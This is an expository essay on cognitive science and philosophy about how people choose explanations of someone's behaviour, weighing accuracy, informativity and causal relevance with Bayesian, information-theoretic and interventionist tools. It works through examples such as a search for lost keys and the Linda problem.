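# Accuracy, informativity and causal relevance as criteria for explaining behaviour

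## What does it mean to choose an explanation of someone's behaviour?

People usually explain what a person did by citing something in her mind, such as what she believed, wanted or intended. Many such statements are true at any moment, but few of them explain the action. Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*. Sally is tipping out her fruit basket to look for her lost keys when her friend Anne walks in and wonders what Sally is thinking. Sally believes that she owns a fruit basket, that it is now upside down and that she has lost her keys. Reporting any of these beliefs would be accurate, but Sally's belief that her keys might be in the basket is the one that answers Anne's question. The belief that the keys are lost comes closest of the others, because Sally would not be searching without it, but it doesn't explain why she is searching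 the basket rather than her coat.

In other cases, a true statement about someone's mind has no bearing on their action. Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni, in *A computational framework for understanding the roles of simplicity and rational support*, describe a driver going far above the speed limit. She may have been late for a meeting, not known the limit, or had a broken speedometer. People may disagree about which of these is most satisfying, but each is an explanation of sorts. Her knowledge that George Washington was the first president doesn't explain her speeding, although she very probably did know it. Jern and colleagues attribute this to a lack of rational support, meaning that the knowledge does nothing to make speeding a sensible choice for her. One could also say that she would have driven just as fast had she never heard of Washington. Both accounts fit this driver, but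 the first concerns whether the action makes sense in light of the belief, while the second concerns whether the belief made any difference to the action.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Psychologists call the everyday vocabulary of mental states "folk psychology", and Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveys what they and philosophers have learned about its use. A belief is a person's view of how things are, a desire is a state of wanting something, and an intention is a commitment to carrying out an action or reaching an aim. In the account Miller considers the most complete, by the psychologist Bertram Malle, a person forms an intention when she has a desire and believes that some act is possible and will serve it. The act is intentional if she is also able to perform it and knows that she is doing so. For example, Sally wants her keys and believes she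 may find them by emptying the basket, so she intends to empty it.

Explanations seldom state the whole set of beliefs and desires behind an action. Miller reports research by Kashima and colleagues in which people favoured desires over beliefs and left out a belief when it was already clear to the listener. Malle uses the term "reason explanation" only for answers that cite a state in the light of which the person acted, and not every true answer to "why did she do it?" does so. "Sally is always losing things" gives the background to her reasons, while "the basket was light enough to lift" explains how she managed it, not why she tried. For unintended behaviour, such as tripping, people cite plain causes. This difference shows in ordinary speech, where people ask for a woman's reasons for choosing a book but would hardly ask for a man's causes for falling over.

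Miller stresses that folk psychology describes how people model one another, and that the states it names may not be what causes their behaviour. Philosophers also disagree about what an intention is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, most recent work follows Donald Davidson's later view and explains intentional action in terms of intending, understood as a mental state. Philosophers inspired by Elizabeth Anscombe oppose this approach. Anscombe saw no sharp distinction between answering "Why are you doing B?" with "I am doing A" and answering it with "I am going to do A".

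Nobody can directly observe another person's mental states. Premack and Woodruff (1978), who were asking what chimpanzees can infer, said that an individual has a "theory of mind" if he attributes mental states to himself and to others. They called it a theory because the states are unobservable and attributing them yields predictions about what others will do. Researchers now use the term in different senses. Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024), in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, consulted a panel of experts and recommended "mentalizing" as the name for the ability, a definition that 90 percent of the panel accepted. They would keep "theory of mind" for one way of exercising the ability, applying folk-psychological knowledge, and 80 percent agreed. The broader sense is still common, and *At the heart of human communication*, a paper on how people understand what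 others mean, uses it. One use of the ability is belief attribution, which means saying that someone believes or knows something.

### Finding out, choosing and judging

To answer Anne's question, someone has to find out what is true of Sally and then choose which of those truths to cite. Anne then has to judge whether what she hears is a good explanation. These three tasks are easy to confuse. Miller similarly distinguishes causal connection (identifying the causes of an event), explanation selection (choosing a few of them to cite) and explanation evaluation (the listener's judgement of the explanation). His first task is narrower, because it covers only causes and not all truths. A bystander who followed his order would therefore never have listed the driver's knowledge of Washington.

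Explaining someone's behaviour involves choosing among its causes, because people hardly ever expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two from a number that Miller says is sometimes infinite. He quotes the philosopher N. R. Hanson's example of a death on the road, which a physician might attribute to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brake, and a civic planner to the tall shrubbery at the turning. All four can be right, so learning more about the crash need not settle which cause to mention. Often the question limits which causes are relevant, since people tend to ask why one thing happened instead of another. If Anne wonders why Sally is emptying the basket instead of searching her coat, it doesn't help to say that Sally lost her keys, because that would have led to either search.

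Miller takes two terms from the psychologist Denis Hilton that help to distinguish finding out what caused a behaviour from choosing which causes to mention. People discount a possible cause, judging it less likely, when they learn something that makes a rival cause more likely. If Anne hears that Sally hid a banknote under the apples, she has less reason to think that Sally is looking for her keys. People background a cause when they still accept it but see that it is not relevant to the question. If Anne had spent the morning looking for the missing keys too, she would still accept them as a cause but would not think them worth mentioning.

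The distinction also matters for research. A listener may reject an explanation because it is false or because it is irrelevant, and researchers cannot tell which from a rating of how good it is alone. Ying and colleagues observe that earlier computational work on theory of mind concentrated on how probable it is that an agent holds a particular belief. Their own experiment examined which belief an observer would choose to attribute, by asking people to rank statements about a player in a computer game.

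### Three criteria for the choice

Ying and colleagues consider three possible standards for choosing an explanation. Accuracy is how probable the statement is, given the evidence. Informativity is how much the statement changes what a given listener believes, which one can measure by the possibilities it rules out or makes less likely. Causal relevance is how much difference the factor cited in the statement made to whether the action occurred. Accuracy therefore varies with the evidence, and informativity with the audience. For example, the statement that Sally has lost her keys is informative to Anne but not to someone who has been helping Sally look for them. Causal relevance seems to vary with neither, because whether a belief made a difference to an action does not depend on who is asking.

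In the game, a player needs a blue key to open a blue door and reach a treasure chest, and the key may be inside one of several closed boxes. The player walks to box 1. The explanation that the player thinks there is a blue key in box 1 does well on all three criteria. It is probably accurate, given the walk. It is also informative, because a listener who had drawn no conclusions about the player's beliefs learns a good deal from it, and causally relevant, because without that belief the player would probably have gone elsewhere.

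Suppose the observer remarks instead that the player believes box 2 is empty. This is almost certainly true and may be quite informative, depending on what the listener already knows. Ying and colleagues nonetheless find it a poorer explanation of the walk to box 1. Unlike the driver's knowledge of Washington, the belief has some bearing on the action, since a player who expected to find the key in box 2 might have gone there. But it is at best a necessary condition of the walk. Any rational player would hold it at that point, and it does not single out box 1. Accuracy and perhaps informativity therefore favour the remark, but causal relevance counts against it.

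Different criteria can favour the same explanation for different reasons. In one round of the game, the player heads for box 1 and not box 3, and the same statement ranks first whether Ying and colleagues score the candidates by accuracy and informativity together or by causal relevance. It ranks first on the combined score because it is both likely and informative, and on causal relevance because the belief it describes was necessary and sufficient for going to box 1. A different statement would have ranked first on accuracy alone.

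### Updating on evidence

Making these criteria exact takes some probability theory. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the share of the B cases in which A also holds, or P(A and B) divided by P(B). Bayes's rule turns a conditional probability around. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior probability, the probability of the hypothesis before considering the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(H | E) is the posterior probability, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

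Suppose there are 1,000 occasions much like the one Anne walked in on. Sally thinks her keys might be in the basket on 100 of them, and she empties it on 80 of those. She also empties it on 18 of the other 900, perhaps to get at a ripe pear. The probability that she holds the belief, given that she is emptying the basket, is therefore 80/98, or about 82 percent, up from a prior of 10 percent. This posterior probability is the accuracy of the statement that Sally thinks her keys might be in the basket, for an observer who has seen her empty it and knows nothing else.

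Priors and likelihoods can favour different hypotheses. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) discuss patients whose symptoms could come from a single disease or from two at once. Because diseases are rare, people might give the single disease a higher prior. If each disease affects one person in a hundred, independently of the other, only one person in ten thousand has both. Bayes' rule combines each hypothesis's prior with its likelihood, a separate number that measures how strongly the hypothesis would lead a doctor to expect the symptoms.

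### Observing and intervening

Conditional probability does not by itself reveal what made a difference to what. The standard illustration is a barometer. Low atmospheric pressure pulls the reading down and also brings storms, so a falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger does not bring one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl drew the consequence for probability theory. Conditioning by Bayes's rule on the event that the barometer reads x, Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, pointed out, gives the same result whether someone observed that reading or set it by hand, and yet nobody would treat the two reports as equally good evidence of a storm. He therefore kept P(y | X = x) for observation and wrote P(y | do(X = x)) for the probability of y when someone fixes X at x by deliberate action. For the barometer,

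P(storm | reading = low) > P(storm)

P(storm | do(reading = low)) = P(storm)

The equality holds because setting the needle stops the pressure from affecting it, while the pressure goes on affecting the weather as before. An intervention, in the sense of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, is "surgical" because it fixes one factor from outside and leaves the other mechanisms in the system alone, so any change in the outcome must come through that factor.

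People appear to distinguish between observing an event and bringing it about. Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005), in *Seeing Versus Doing*, taught participants about substances in animals' blood. In one version a substance P, high in half the animals, always raises two others, H and X, and X in turn raises S. Anyone who observes a high level of H can infer that P is high, and therefore that X and S are high too. If an experimenter raises H by inoculation, H is no longer evidence about P, and the probability of a high S stays at 50 percent. Across four experiments, participants learned only by observation, but they still made different predictions depending on whether they took an event to be merely observed or caused by a person.

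Behaviour has its barometers too. Sally's muttering may be excellent evidence that she is about to tip out the basket, but hushing her would not save the fruit. To ask whether her belief made a difference is to ask about

P(Sally empties the basket | do(Sally does not think her keys might be in it))

with the rest of her mind and her kitchen as they were. Showing her the keys on their hook would not be the right intervention. It would remove her belief about the basket, but it would also remove her belief that the keys are lost, and the search would end for that reason alone. The change to imagine takes away only the thought that the keys might be in the basket, after which Sally would presumably leave the fruit where it was and go on looking somewhere else.

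## Why is the most probable explanation often a poor one?

Accuracy has a strong claim to come first among the three criteria, because a false explanation misleads. If someone tells Anne that Sally is looking for a ripe pear when Sally is really looking for keys, Anne may fetch a pear, which won't help her. Accuracy also usually comes first in computational models of mind-reading. In Bayesian theory of mind, an observer starts from a model of how a person with given beliefs and goals would act, and uses it to infer the person's beliefs from their actions. The score of a belief attribution is its posterior probability given those actions.

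Ying and colleagues compute accuracy in this way for the player looking for a blue key. They represent the player's beliefs as probabilities for each possible arrangement of keys in the boxes, and assume that she usually takes the route that seems to take the least effort given those probabilities. The player "believes" that there is a blue key in box 1 if the probability she gives it passes a threshold, and "knows" it if the key is also there. An observer using the model lists the possible combinations of box contents and beliefs, updates the probability of each based on the player's moves so far, and adds up the probabilities of the combinations in which the statement is true.

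### The advantage of weak statements

As a standard for choosing what to tell someone, probability has a built-in bias towards telling them little. If statement A entails statement B, then B is true whenever A is, and perhaps on other occasions too:

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A)

An explanation becomes more probable as it is made weaker, but Anne learns less from it. In the earlier example of 1,000 occasions, Sally emptied the basket on 80 of the 100 when she thought her keys might be in it and on 18 of the other 900. Suppose that on 300 of those 900 she thought the keys might be elsewhere in the kitchen, and that she emptied the basket on 6 of those 300. The weaker statement that Sally thinks her keys might be in the kitchen is then true on 86 of the 98 occasions when she empties the basket, or 88 percent, against 82 percent for the statement about the basket. "Sally thinks her keys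 might be somewhere" would be more probable still, and "Sally has some belief or other" is certain to be true.

Ying and colleagues reduce this bias by giving every statement an even chance of being true at the outset. Otherwise a vague statement would start with a higher probability than a precise one, because it is true of more possible states of mind. With Sally's figures, the correction reverses the order. She empties the basket on 80 percent of the occasions when she has the basket belief and on 2 percent of the rest, so from an even start the probability of the basket belief is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.02), or 98 percent. For the kitchen belief, the rates are 21.5 percent (86 of 400) and 2 percent (12 of 600), which gives 91 percent.

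The corrected numbers measure how well the action distinguishes a statement from its denial. They are no longer the probability that the statement is true, which is still 82 or 88 percent on Anne's evidence. The correction also does not help with beliefs that any observer would take for granted. For example, it is nearly certain from any reasonable starting point that Sally believes the basket is upside down.

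### Likely explanations and lovely ones

In his book *Inference to the Best Explanation*, the philosopher Peter Lipton distinguished the likeliest explanation, which the evidence supports best, from the loveliest, which would provide the most understanding if it were true. One of his examples is the claim that opium sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power", which is very probably true but explains almost nothing. A conspiracy theory, by contrast, can make sense of many odd facts and still be very improbable. Lipton proposed that people often work out which explanation is likeliest by asking which is loveliest.

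Douven and Mirabile (2018), in *Best, Second-Best, and Good-Enough Explanations*, looked for this habit in three experiments. In one comparison, described in Mirabile and Lombrozo's *Explanatory Considerations Guide Pursuit*, participants read about six events, such as a flood, a murder or a patient's symptoms, each with two possible explanations. Some rated how well each explanation accounted for the event. Others rated how probable each one was and decided whether to accept the better one as true. The average quality ratings predicted acceptance more closely than the probability ratings did, even though the probability ratings came from the same people who decided what to accept. People were also less willing to accept the best explanation when its rival was good.

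Ratings of quality and probability are hard to separate, however. Mirabile and Lombrozo used nearly the same stories but had each participant give both ratings, which correlated at 0.73 for the better explanations and 0.78 for the others. Quality ratings then added nothing to probability ratings in predicting which hypothesis participants would investigate first. In a second study, they compared an explanation with one cause to an explanation with two, and told participants which was "quite probable" and which "quite improbable". This time quality ratings predicted the choice and probability ratings added nothing. There is therefore evidence that people go by something besides probability, but it is uneven. Accepting an explanation also differs from choosing what to tell someone.

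### Measuring what a listener learns

Information theory has a measure of how far a statement changes a listener's beliefs, the Kullback–Leibler divergence or information gain. If a listener's probabilities for a set of possibilities are Q before and P after, the gain is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) × log₂ [P(i) / Q(i)]

The sum is over the possibilities, and it is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. Here there are only two possibilities, since Sally either thinks her keys might be in the basket or does not. If Anne believes the speaker, her probability that Sally has this belief goes to 1, and the sum reduces to log₂(1/q), where q is the probability she gave it before.

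If Anne hasn't yet noticed the basket and gives the belief a probability of 10 percent, she gains log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, from the sentence. If she has seen Sally tipping out the fruit and drawn the natural conclusion, she already gives it 82 percent and gains about 0.3 bits. A friend who has helped with the search and is 99 percent sure gains about 0.01. If Anne only half trusts the speaker and moves from 10 percent to 80 percent, she gains 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.9), or just under 2 bits.

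Computing informativity requires specifying a listener. Ying and colleagues chose a listener who can see the game board but has concluded nothing from the player's moves, and they also tried one who cannot see the board at all. If the speaker and listener had the same evidence, a statement with probability p would carry log₂(1/p) bits, and any gain in accuracy would be a loss in informativity. An explanation can score highly on both criteria only when the speaker has seen or worked out something that the listener has not.

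Informativity alone would be a worse guide than accuracy, because it doesn't depend on whether an explanation is true. If Anne came to believe that Sally thinks the basket is haunted, she would gain many bits of information, all of them misleading. A workable rule has to combine accuracy and informativity.

### Trading accuracy against informativity

Psychologists first studied the combination in estimates of quantities. In 1995 Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster showed people pairs of interval estimates together with the right answer, and asked which estimate was better. They found that people's choices followed a penalty with two parts:

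penalty = |truth − midpoint| / width + α × log(width)

An interval estimate incurs a penalty for its error relative to its width, and another for the width itself, weighted by α. Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025), in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated the study with new items. One was the number of United Nations member states, which is 193. Participants preferred "165 to 185" to "40 to 300" 76 percent of the time, although only the wider interval contains the right answer. With α at 0.49, the value that best fitted the new data, the penalties are about 2.8 for the wide interval and 2.4 for the narrow one. People also favour narrow intervals when they make their own estimates. When Yaniv and Foster asked for intervals that participants were 95 percent sure of, only about 45 percent of the intervals contained the answer.

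*Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) extends the idea to questions of any kind. Latif has offers from four law schools. Of past applicants with the same choice, 38 percent went to Yale, 30 percent to Harvard, 20 percent to Stanford and 12 percent to NYU. "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both natural guesses about where he will go. "Not Yale" is an odd guess, although at 62 percent it is far more probable than "Yale". "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is also odd, although at 70 percent it is slightly more probable than "Yale or Harvard" at 68 percent.

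Their proposal is that a false guess is worth nothing and a true one is worth more the more options it excludes. The expected value of a guess is

P(guess) × J^(share of options excluded)

where J, which is at least 1, represents how much the guesser cares about informativity. The table gives the values for the four sensible guesses, with the best guess for each J in bold.

| Guess | Probability | Share excluded | J = 2 | J = 6 | J = 20 |
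|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.38 | 3/4 | 0.64 | 1.46 | **3.59** |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 1/2 | 0.96 | **1.67** | 3.04 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | 1/4 | **1.05** | 1.38 | 1.86 |
| One of the four | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At J = 1 only probability counts, so the empty answer is best, and it remains best until J reaches 1.67. Naming three schools is then best up to 2.80, naming two is best up to 10.25, and naming Yale alone is best beyond that. The odd guesses are never best. "Not Yale" excludes one school, as "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" does, but is less probable. Adding that it is cold in London today makes a guess less probable without excluding another school. The best guess also depends on the question. If someone asks whether Latif will go to Yale, there are only two options and each answer excludes one of them, so "no" is better because it is more probable,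 at 62 percent.

Dorst and Mandelkern name the philosopher Isaac Levi as their closest precursor. Levi's 1967 rule scores a guess by its probability minus a penalty proportional to the share of options it leaves open. Dorst and Mandelkern object that the rule can rank a contradiction above a sensible guess. If the penalty weight is 0.8 and the question is whether Latif will go to Yale, "yes" scores 0.38 − 0.8 × ½, or −0.02, while "he will and he won't" scores zero.

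The share of options excluded is a cruder measure than information gain. A listener who knew the past figures would gain 3.1 bits on learning that Latif had chosen NYU and only 1.4 on learning that he had chosen Yale, but both answers exclude three schools. Dorst and Mandelkern prefer the cruder measure because nobody should treat a guess as new information. If everyone knows that a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the guess "heads" changes no one's mind but is still better than "tails". A speaker explaining Sally to Anne usually does have new information, so information gain suits that case better. The two rules still have the same form. In logarithms, Dorst and Mandelkern's value is an accuracy term plus a weighted informativity term, and Ying and colleagues also combine their own two measures in a weighted sum.

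### The conjunction fallacy

The trade-off may also explain a famous error. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda to participants as a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then asked whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the conjunction, although a conjunction can never be more probable than one of its parts.

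Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that people rank the two statements by their value as guesses. Linda may or may not be a bank teller and may or may not be a feminist, which makes four possibilities. "Bank teller" excludes half of them and "feminist bank teller" excludes three quarters, so the conjunction has the higher value when

P(feminist and teller) × J^(3/4) > P(teller) × J^(1/2)

This simplifies to P(feminist | teller) > 1 / J^(1/4). If this probability is 0.8, any J above 2.44 is enough, which is a much weaker preference for informativity than a person needs to guess Yale alone. Dorst and Mandelkern do not regard "feminist bank teller" as a good guess. "Feminist and not a bank teller" would be much better, but the experimenters did not offer it.

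If this is right, the error should become more common as the added detail becomes more probable, whatever the detail is about. Tentori and Crupi told people about a man called Mark who held anywhere from none to all of the 100 tickets in a lottery. The more tickets he held, the more people ranked "Mark is a scientist and will win the lottery" above "Mark is a scientist". Yates and Carlson found the error 56 percent of the time with two probable but unrelated events, a rise in Michigan's income tax and an Academy Award for Bo Derek. The error also becomes less common when researchers ask how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. Each number is then a complete answer to its own question, so the extra detail gives no advantage.

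Tversky and Kahneman had considered a similar explanation and thought it unlikely that people who hear a question about probability would answer one about informational value. Dorst and Mandelkern reply that people weigh up guesses whenever they think or talk, so doing it is a natural default. This reply explains ratings better than bets. Some people bet on the conjunction, where only the probability of winning should matter, and Dorst and Mandelkern accept that this is a mistake. They also accept that the fallacy may have other causes. Their account implies that, in research on explanation, someone who calls an explanation "more probable" may be partly responding to how much it would tell them.

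### Disputes over the formula

Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, accepts the idea of a trade-off but not the formula, and uses "specificity" for the share of options a guess excludes. He first objects to how the formula handles cases where every option is equally likely. Under the formula, someone with J = 4 is indifferent between guessing "heads" and "heads or tails" on a coin toss, but should name exactly four of the six numbers on a die roll. Skipper finds this arbitrary, since a die offers no more reason than a coin to prefer one size of guess. A fair bookmaker would pay six dollars on a single number and one dollar on "any number", and a risk-neutral person would not care which bet she took.

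His other complaint is that irrelevant options change the ranking. Suppose Tiger Woods has a 98 percent chance of winning a golf tournament, Phil Mickelson has 1 percent, and the other players share the rest. With J = 5, "Woods" ranks above "Woods or Mickelson" if there is only one other player. If 157 others share the last 1 percent, "Woods or Mickelson" ranks higher, although neither man's chances have changed. This happens because "Woods" excludes one more player than "Woods or Mickelson" does, and one player is a smaller share of a larger field.

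Skipper replaces the share excluded with log(N/c), where N is the number of options and c the number the guess leaves open. The value of a guess becomes

P(guess) × J^log(N/c), which equals P(guess) × (N/c)^(log J)

N now multiplies the value of every guess by the same factor, so adding players cannot change the order of the guesses. When J equals e, the base of natural logarithms, the value is P(guess) × N/c, which is 1 for every guess about a fair coin or a fair die. Latif's case still works under the amendment because each of the four sensible guesses is still best for some J, though the values of J are different from before.

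Some guesses, however, are not the best at any value of J. In a race where Ajax has a 50 percent chance, Benji 26 and Cody 24, "Ajax or Benji" is never the best guess. If the chances are 50, 30 and 20, it is best when J is between 1.73 and 1.97. Skipper thinks it is reasonable to exclude the guess in the first race, because it is strange to name Benji and leave out Cody when their chances are almost equal. Dorst and Mandelkern agree that the guess is strange but would permit it. They attribute the strangeness to a preference for guesses that stand out clearly from their rivals.

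Dorst and Mandelkern also disagree with Skipper about whether the best guess should depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other players. If Woods has a 50 percent chance of winning, Mickelson 40 and a single rival 10, "Woods" seems a fair guess. If a hundred amateurs share that 10 percent, Woods and Mickelson stand out as a pair. Skipper is tempted to switch to "Woods or Mickelson" in the second case but thinks the temptation does not hold up on reflection, whereas Dorst and Mandelkern count a similar prediction as support for their own theory. The same problem arises for explanations of behaviour, where the speaker is not given a list of options. How specific "she thinks her keys might be in the basket" is depends on whether the alternatives are "in the basket or not" or every hiding place in the house.

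Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, do not use an expected value. They call a guess permissible if no other guess is at least as good on both accuracy and specificity and better on one of them. This rule permits Latif the same four guesses as before and readmits "Ajax or Benji". It needs neither J nor an exact measure of specificity, but it does not recommend one permissible guess over another. That would require a further view about how much accuracy is worth losing for a more specific guess. On the conjunction fallacy, they suggest that people have only rough probabilities for Linda, perhaps within 10 percent either way. If "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" seem about equally probable, "feminist bank teller" is the better guess because it is more specific and seems no less accurate. This account requires less arithmetic from people than Dorst and Mandelkern's,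 but it does not specify how close two probabilities must be before someone treats them as equal.

### Guessing as compression

Quillien and colleagues doubt that specificity has value in itself. They treat a guess as a summary of the speaker's beliefs about all the possible outcomes. Suppose someone gives Germany a 45 percent chance of winning the World Cup, France 40, Brazil 10 and Italy 5. "Germany or Italy" is more probable than "Germany", but it would lead a listener to think that Italy had a better chance than France. "Any of them might win" suggests that all four have about the same chance.

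In their model, the listener assumes that each outcome in the guess is a fixed number of times as likely as each outcome left out. If that number is 4 and the listener knows that the next ball from a box could be red, green, blue or yellow, the guess "red or green" leads the listener to infer a 40 percent chance each for red and green and 10 percent each for blue and yellow. The best guess is the one that brings the listener's probabilities closest to the speaker's. The measure of closeness is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, now between these two sets of probabilities.

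The two accounts usually agree, but they disagree about a box with five red balls, three blue, three yellow and one green. If the listener takes named colours to be twice as likely as unnamed ones, the divergence is 0.080 bits for "red", 0.093 for "red or blue", 0.066 for "red, blue or yellow" and 0.175 for all four colours. Lower divergence is better, so naming one colour or three is better than naming two. Dorst and Mandelkern's formula cannot produce this pattern, because anyone who cares enough about specificity to prefer one colour to two must also prefer two to three. Quillien (2025), in *Experimenting With Guesses*, gives the intuitive reason that "red or blue" wrongly implies that blue is more common than yellow.

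Four experiments tested the models, three of them with boxes of this kind. In the first, which had two versions with 38 and 39 participants, people rated guesses that the experimenters had composed. Probability alone fitted the average ratings about as well as any other model did, and about half of the participants rated guesses by probability alone. But when a box held nine balls of one colour and one of each other colour, people on average rated a guess naming only the common colour higher than one naming three colours, although the three-colour guess was more likely to be right.

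Rating guesses is a slightly unnatural task, and when 64 people composed their own, plain probability predicted their guesses poorly. It implies that everyone should always name all four colours, which was the most common choice only when the colours were equally frequent. Only 2 percent of guesses named a colour while leaving out a more frequent one. Compression fitted the group's choices best, with a correlation of 0.96 against 0.93 for the trade-off. For the five-three-three-one box, people mostly named one colour or three. Yet the trade-off was the better model for 27 individuals and compression for only 15. Some participants always named a single colour, which took the fewest clicks, and a high J fits that habit well.

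In the third experiment, 36 people read someone else's guess and judged which of two boxes the guesser had been looking at. Their judgements correlated at 0.79 with the compression model's predictions. The plain probability model did equally well, so although the experiment shows that listeners can infer a good deal from a guess, it doesn't show which model they use. In the fourth experiment, the repeat of Yaniv and Foster's study, the trade-off model did slightly better than the compression model, with a correlation of 0.92 against 0.87.

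Quillien and colleagues do not see the trade-off as a strict rival to their own account. Aiming for guesses that are probable and specific may be how people summarise what they think without much calculation. Their account also covers the Linda problem. "Bank teller" wrongly suggests that both of the possibilities in which Linda works at a bank are likely, whereas "feminist bank teller" wrongly suggests this of only one, so the conjunction is the less bad of two bad summaries.

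### True, informative and beside the point

Suppose Sally told the speaker this morning that her sister is getting divorced. The speaker is 99 percent sure that Sally believes this, while Anne would have put the chance at 2 percent, so hearing about the belief gives Anne 5.6 bits of information. The statement that Sally thinks her keys might be in the basket is 82 percent probable and gives Anne at most 3.3 bits. The statement about the sister is more accurate and more informative, so it scores higher however the two criteria are weighted, even though it has nothing to do with the fruit on the floor.

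Dorst and Mandelkern could reply that the divorce of Sally's sister doesn't answer the question, since they require a guess to be made up of options that the question leaves open. But Anne's question, taken literally, was what Sally was thinking, and the divorce may well be part of the answer. To exclude it, we have to interpret the question as what led Sally to empty the basket, and list only the beliefs that could have done so. Making that list already requires a judgement about causes. The trade-off can then weigh those beliefs by their probability and detail, but it has no term for which of them produced the behaviour.

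## Can a true and informative statement fail to explain?

The news that Sally's sister is getting divorced gives Anne no reason to expect fruit on the floor. One could therefore exclude it without mentioning causes, by requiring an explanation to make the behaviour more probable. A similar idea underlies the deductive-nomological model, which started the modern debate about scientific explanation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*. Carl Hempel, the model's most influential advocate, held that an explanation is an argument whose premises state at least one general law and some particular facts, from which the event follows. For example, a metal rod grew longer because someone heated it, and metals expand when heated. Hempel thought such arguments give understanding because they show that the event was to be expected. If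 the only available laws are statistical, the premises make the event highly probable instead of certain.

*Purely Probabilistic Measures of Explanatory Power* (Roche and Sober, 2022) quotes two well-known counterexamples. In Wesley Salmon's, John Jones regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and avoids pregnancy, as every man who takes them does. In Henry Kyburg's, a sample of table salt dissolves in water after someone casts a dissolving spell on it, as all salt under such a spell does. Both arguments are valid, and both rest on generalisations without exceptions. But Jones would have avoided pregnancy without the pills, and the salt would have dissolved without the spell.

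The examples suggest comparing an event's probability with and without the factor that is supposed to explain it. Salmon proposed that a factor must be statistically relevant to an event to explain it, meaning that it must change the event's probability. A man's probability of avoiding pregnancy is 1 whether or not he takes the pills, so by this test the pills don't explain why he avoids it.

### Explanation as a reduction in surprise

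Whether a fact changes a probability can depend on what else the listener knows. Gärdenfors (1980), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations*, argued that one can only assess an explanation relative to a state of knowledge, in which it must raise the probability of the event in a non-trivial way. This creates a difficulty. Someone who asks why David has the flu already knows that he has it, and nothing can raise a probability of 1. Chajewska and Halpern (2013), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, describe Gärdenfors's solution, which is to use the probabilities the listener would have if she gave up her belief in the event and kept as many of her other beliefs as possible. If P⁻ stands for these probabilities, X explains E when

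P⁻(E | X) > P⁻(E)

and the listener does not already know X. "David was playing with Sara, who has the flu" passes this test for most listeners.

The theory accounts well for differences between listeners. In one of Gärdenfors's examples, Mr Johansson has lung cancer after working with asbestos for many years. A close friend who knows about his job needs to hear that 70 percent of people who work with asbestos develop the disease. Someone who knows the statistic but doesn't know Johansson needs to hear about his job, and someone who knows neither him nor the statistic needs to hear both facts.

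Jones's pills are a harder case. If the listener knows that Jones is a man, hearing about the pills doesn't change the probability that he avoids pregnancy, so they correctly don't count as an explanation under the theory. But Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, point out that the pills could make the outcome less surprising to someone with other beliefs. Suppose a listener knows Jones only as a surname on a list. Half of the people on it are men. A tenth of the men and half of the women take the pills, which always work, and 40 percent of the women who don't take them become pregnant. She therefore gives Jones a 90 percent chance of having avoided pregnancy, which rises to 100 percent when she hears that Jones takes the pills. The statement is true and new to her, and it removes all her surprise, but the pills still made no difference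 to whether Jones became pregnant.

Effects and symptoms raise a similar problem. If Bob knows that a disease produces a certain symptom, learning that David has the symptom raises Bob's probability that David has the disease. Gärdenfors would call the symptom an explanation of the disease, though not a causal one. Chajewska and Halpern reply that all explanations are causal and that Bob would not accept this one. The symptom would instead be a good answer to the question of why the doctor believes that David has the disease. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, object that Gärdenfors's theory confuses correlation with causation, because it makes a falling barometer a powerful explanation of rain. Their own measure of explanatory power counts only cases in which the factor is an actual cause of the event, so the barometer scores zero.

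### Measuring explanatory power

Schupbach and Sprenger (2011), in *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, turned the reduction of surprise into a number. The explanatory power of a hypothesis h for an event e is

[P(h | e) − P(h | not e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not e)]

The measure is 1 when h guarantees e, 0 when the two are independent, and −1 when h rules e out. Schupbach and Sprenger derived the formula from seven conditions. For example, power must increase with the statistical relevance of h to e, and the more h explains e, the less it must explain e not happening. The first four conditions determine how any two explanations rank, and the other three determine the exact numbers.

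Bayes's rule shows what the ranking depends on:

P(h | e) / P(h | not e) = [P(e | h) / P(not e | h)] ÷ [P(e) / P(not e)]

The measure rises with this ratio, and the final bracket is the same for every hypothesis about the same event. Rival hypotheses therefore rank by how probable each would make the event, however improbable they are themselves, so power cannot replace accuracy. Chajewska and Halpern criticise Gärdenfors's theory for ranking hypotheses in the same way. They say that if two diseases would make a symptom equally probable, one should prefer the more common disease, unless a trusted expert has already said which disease the patient has.

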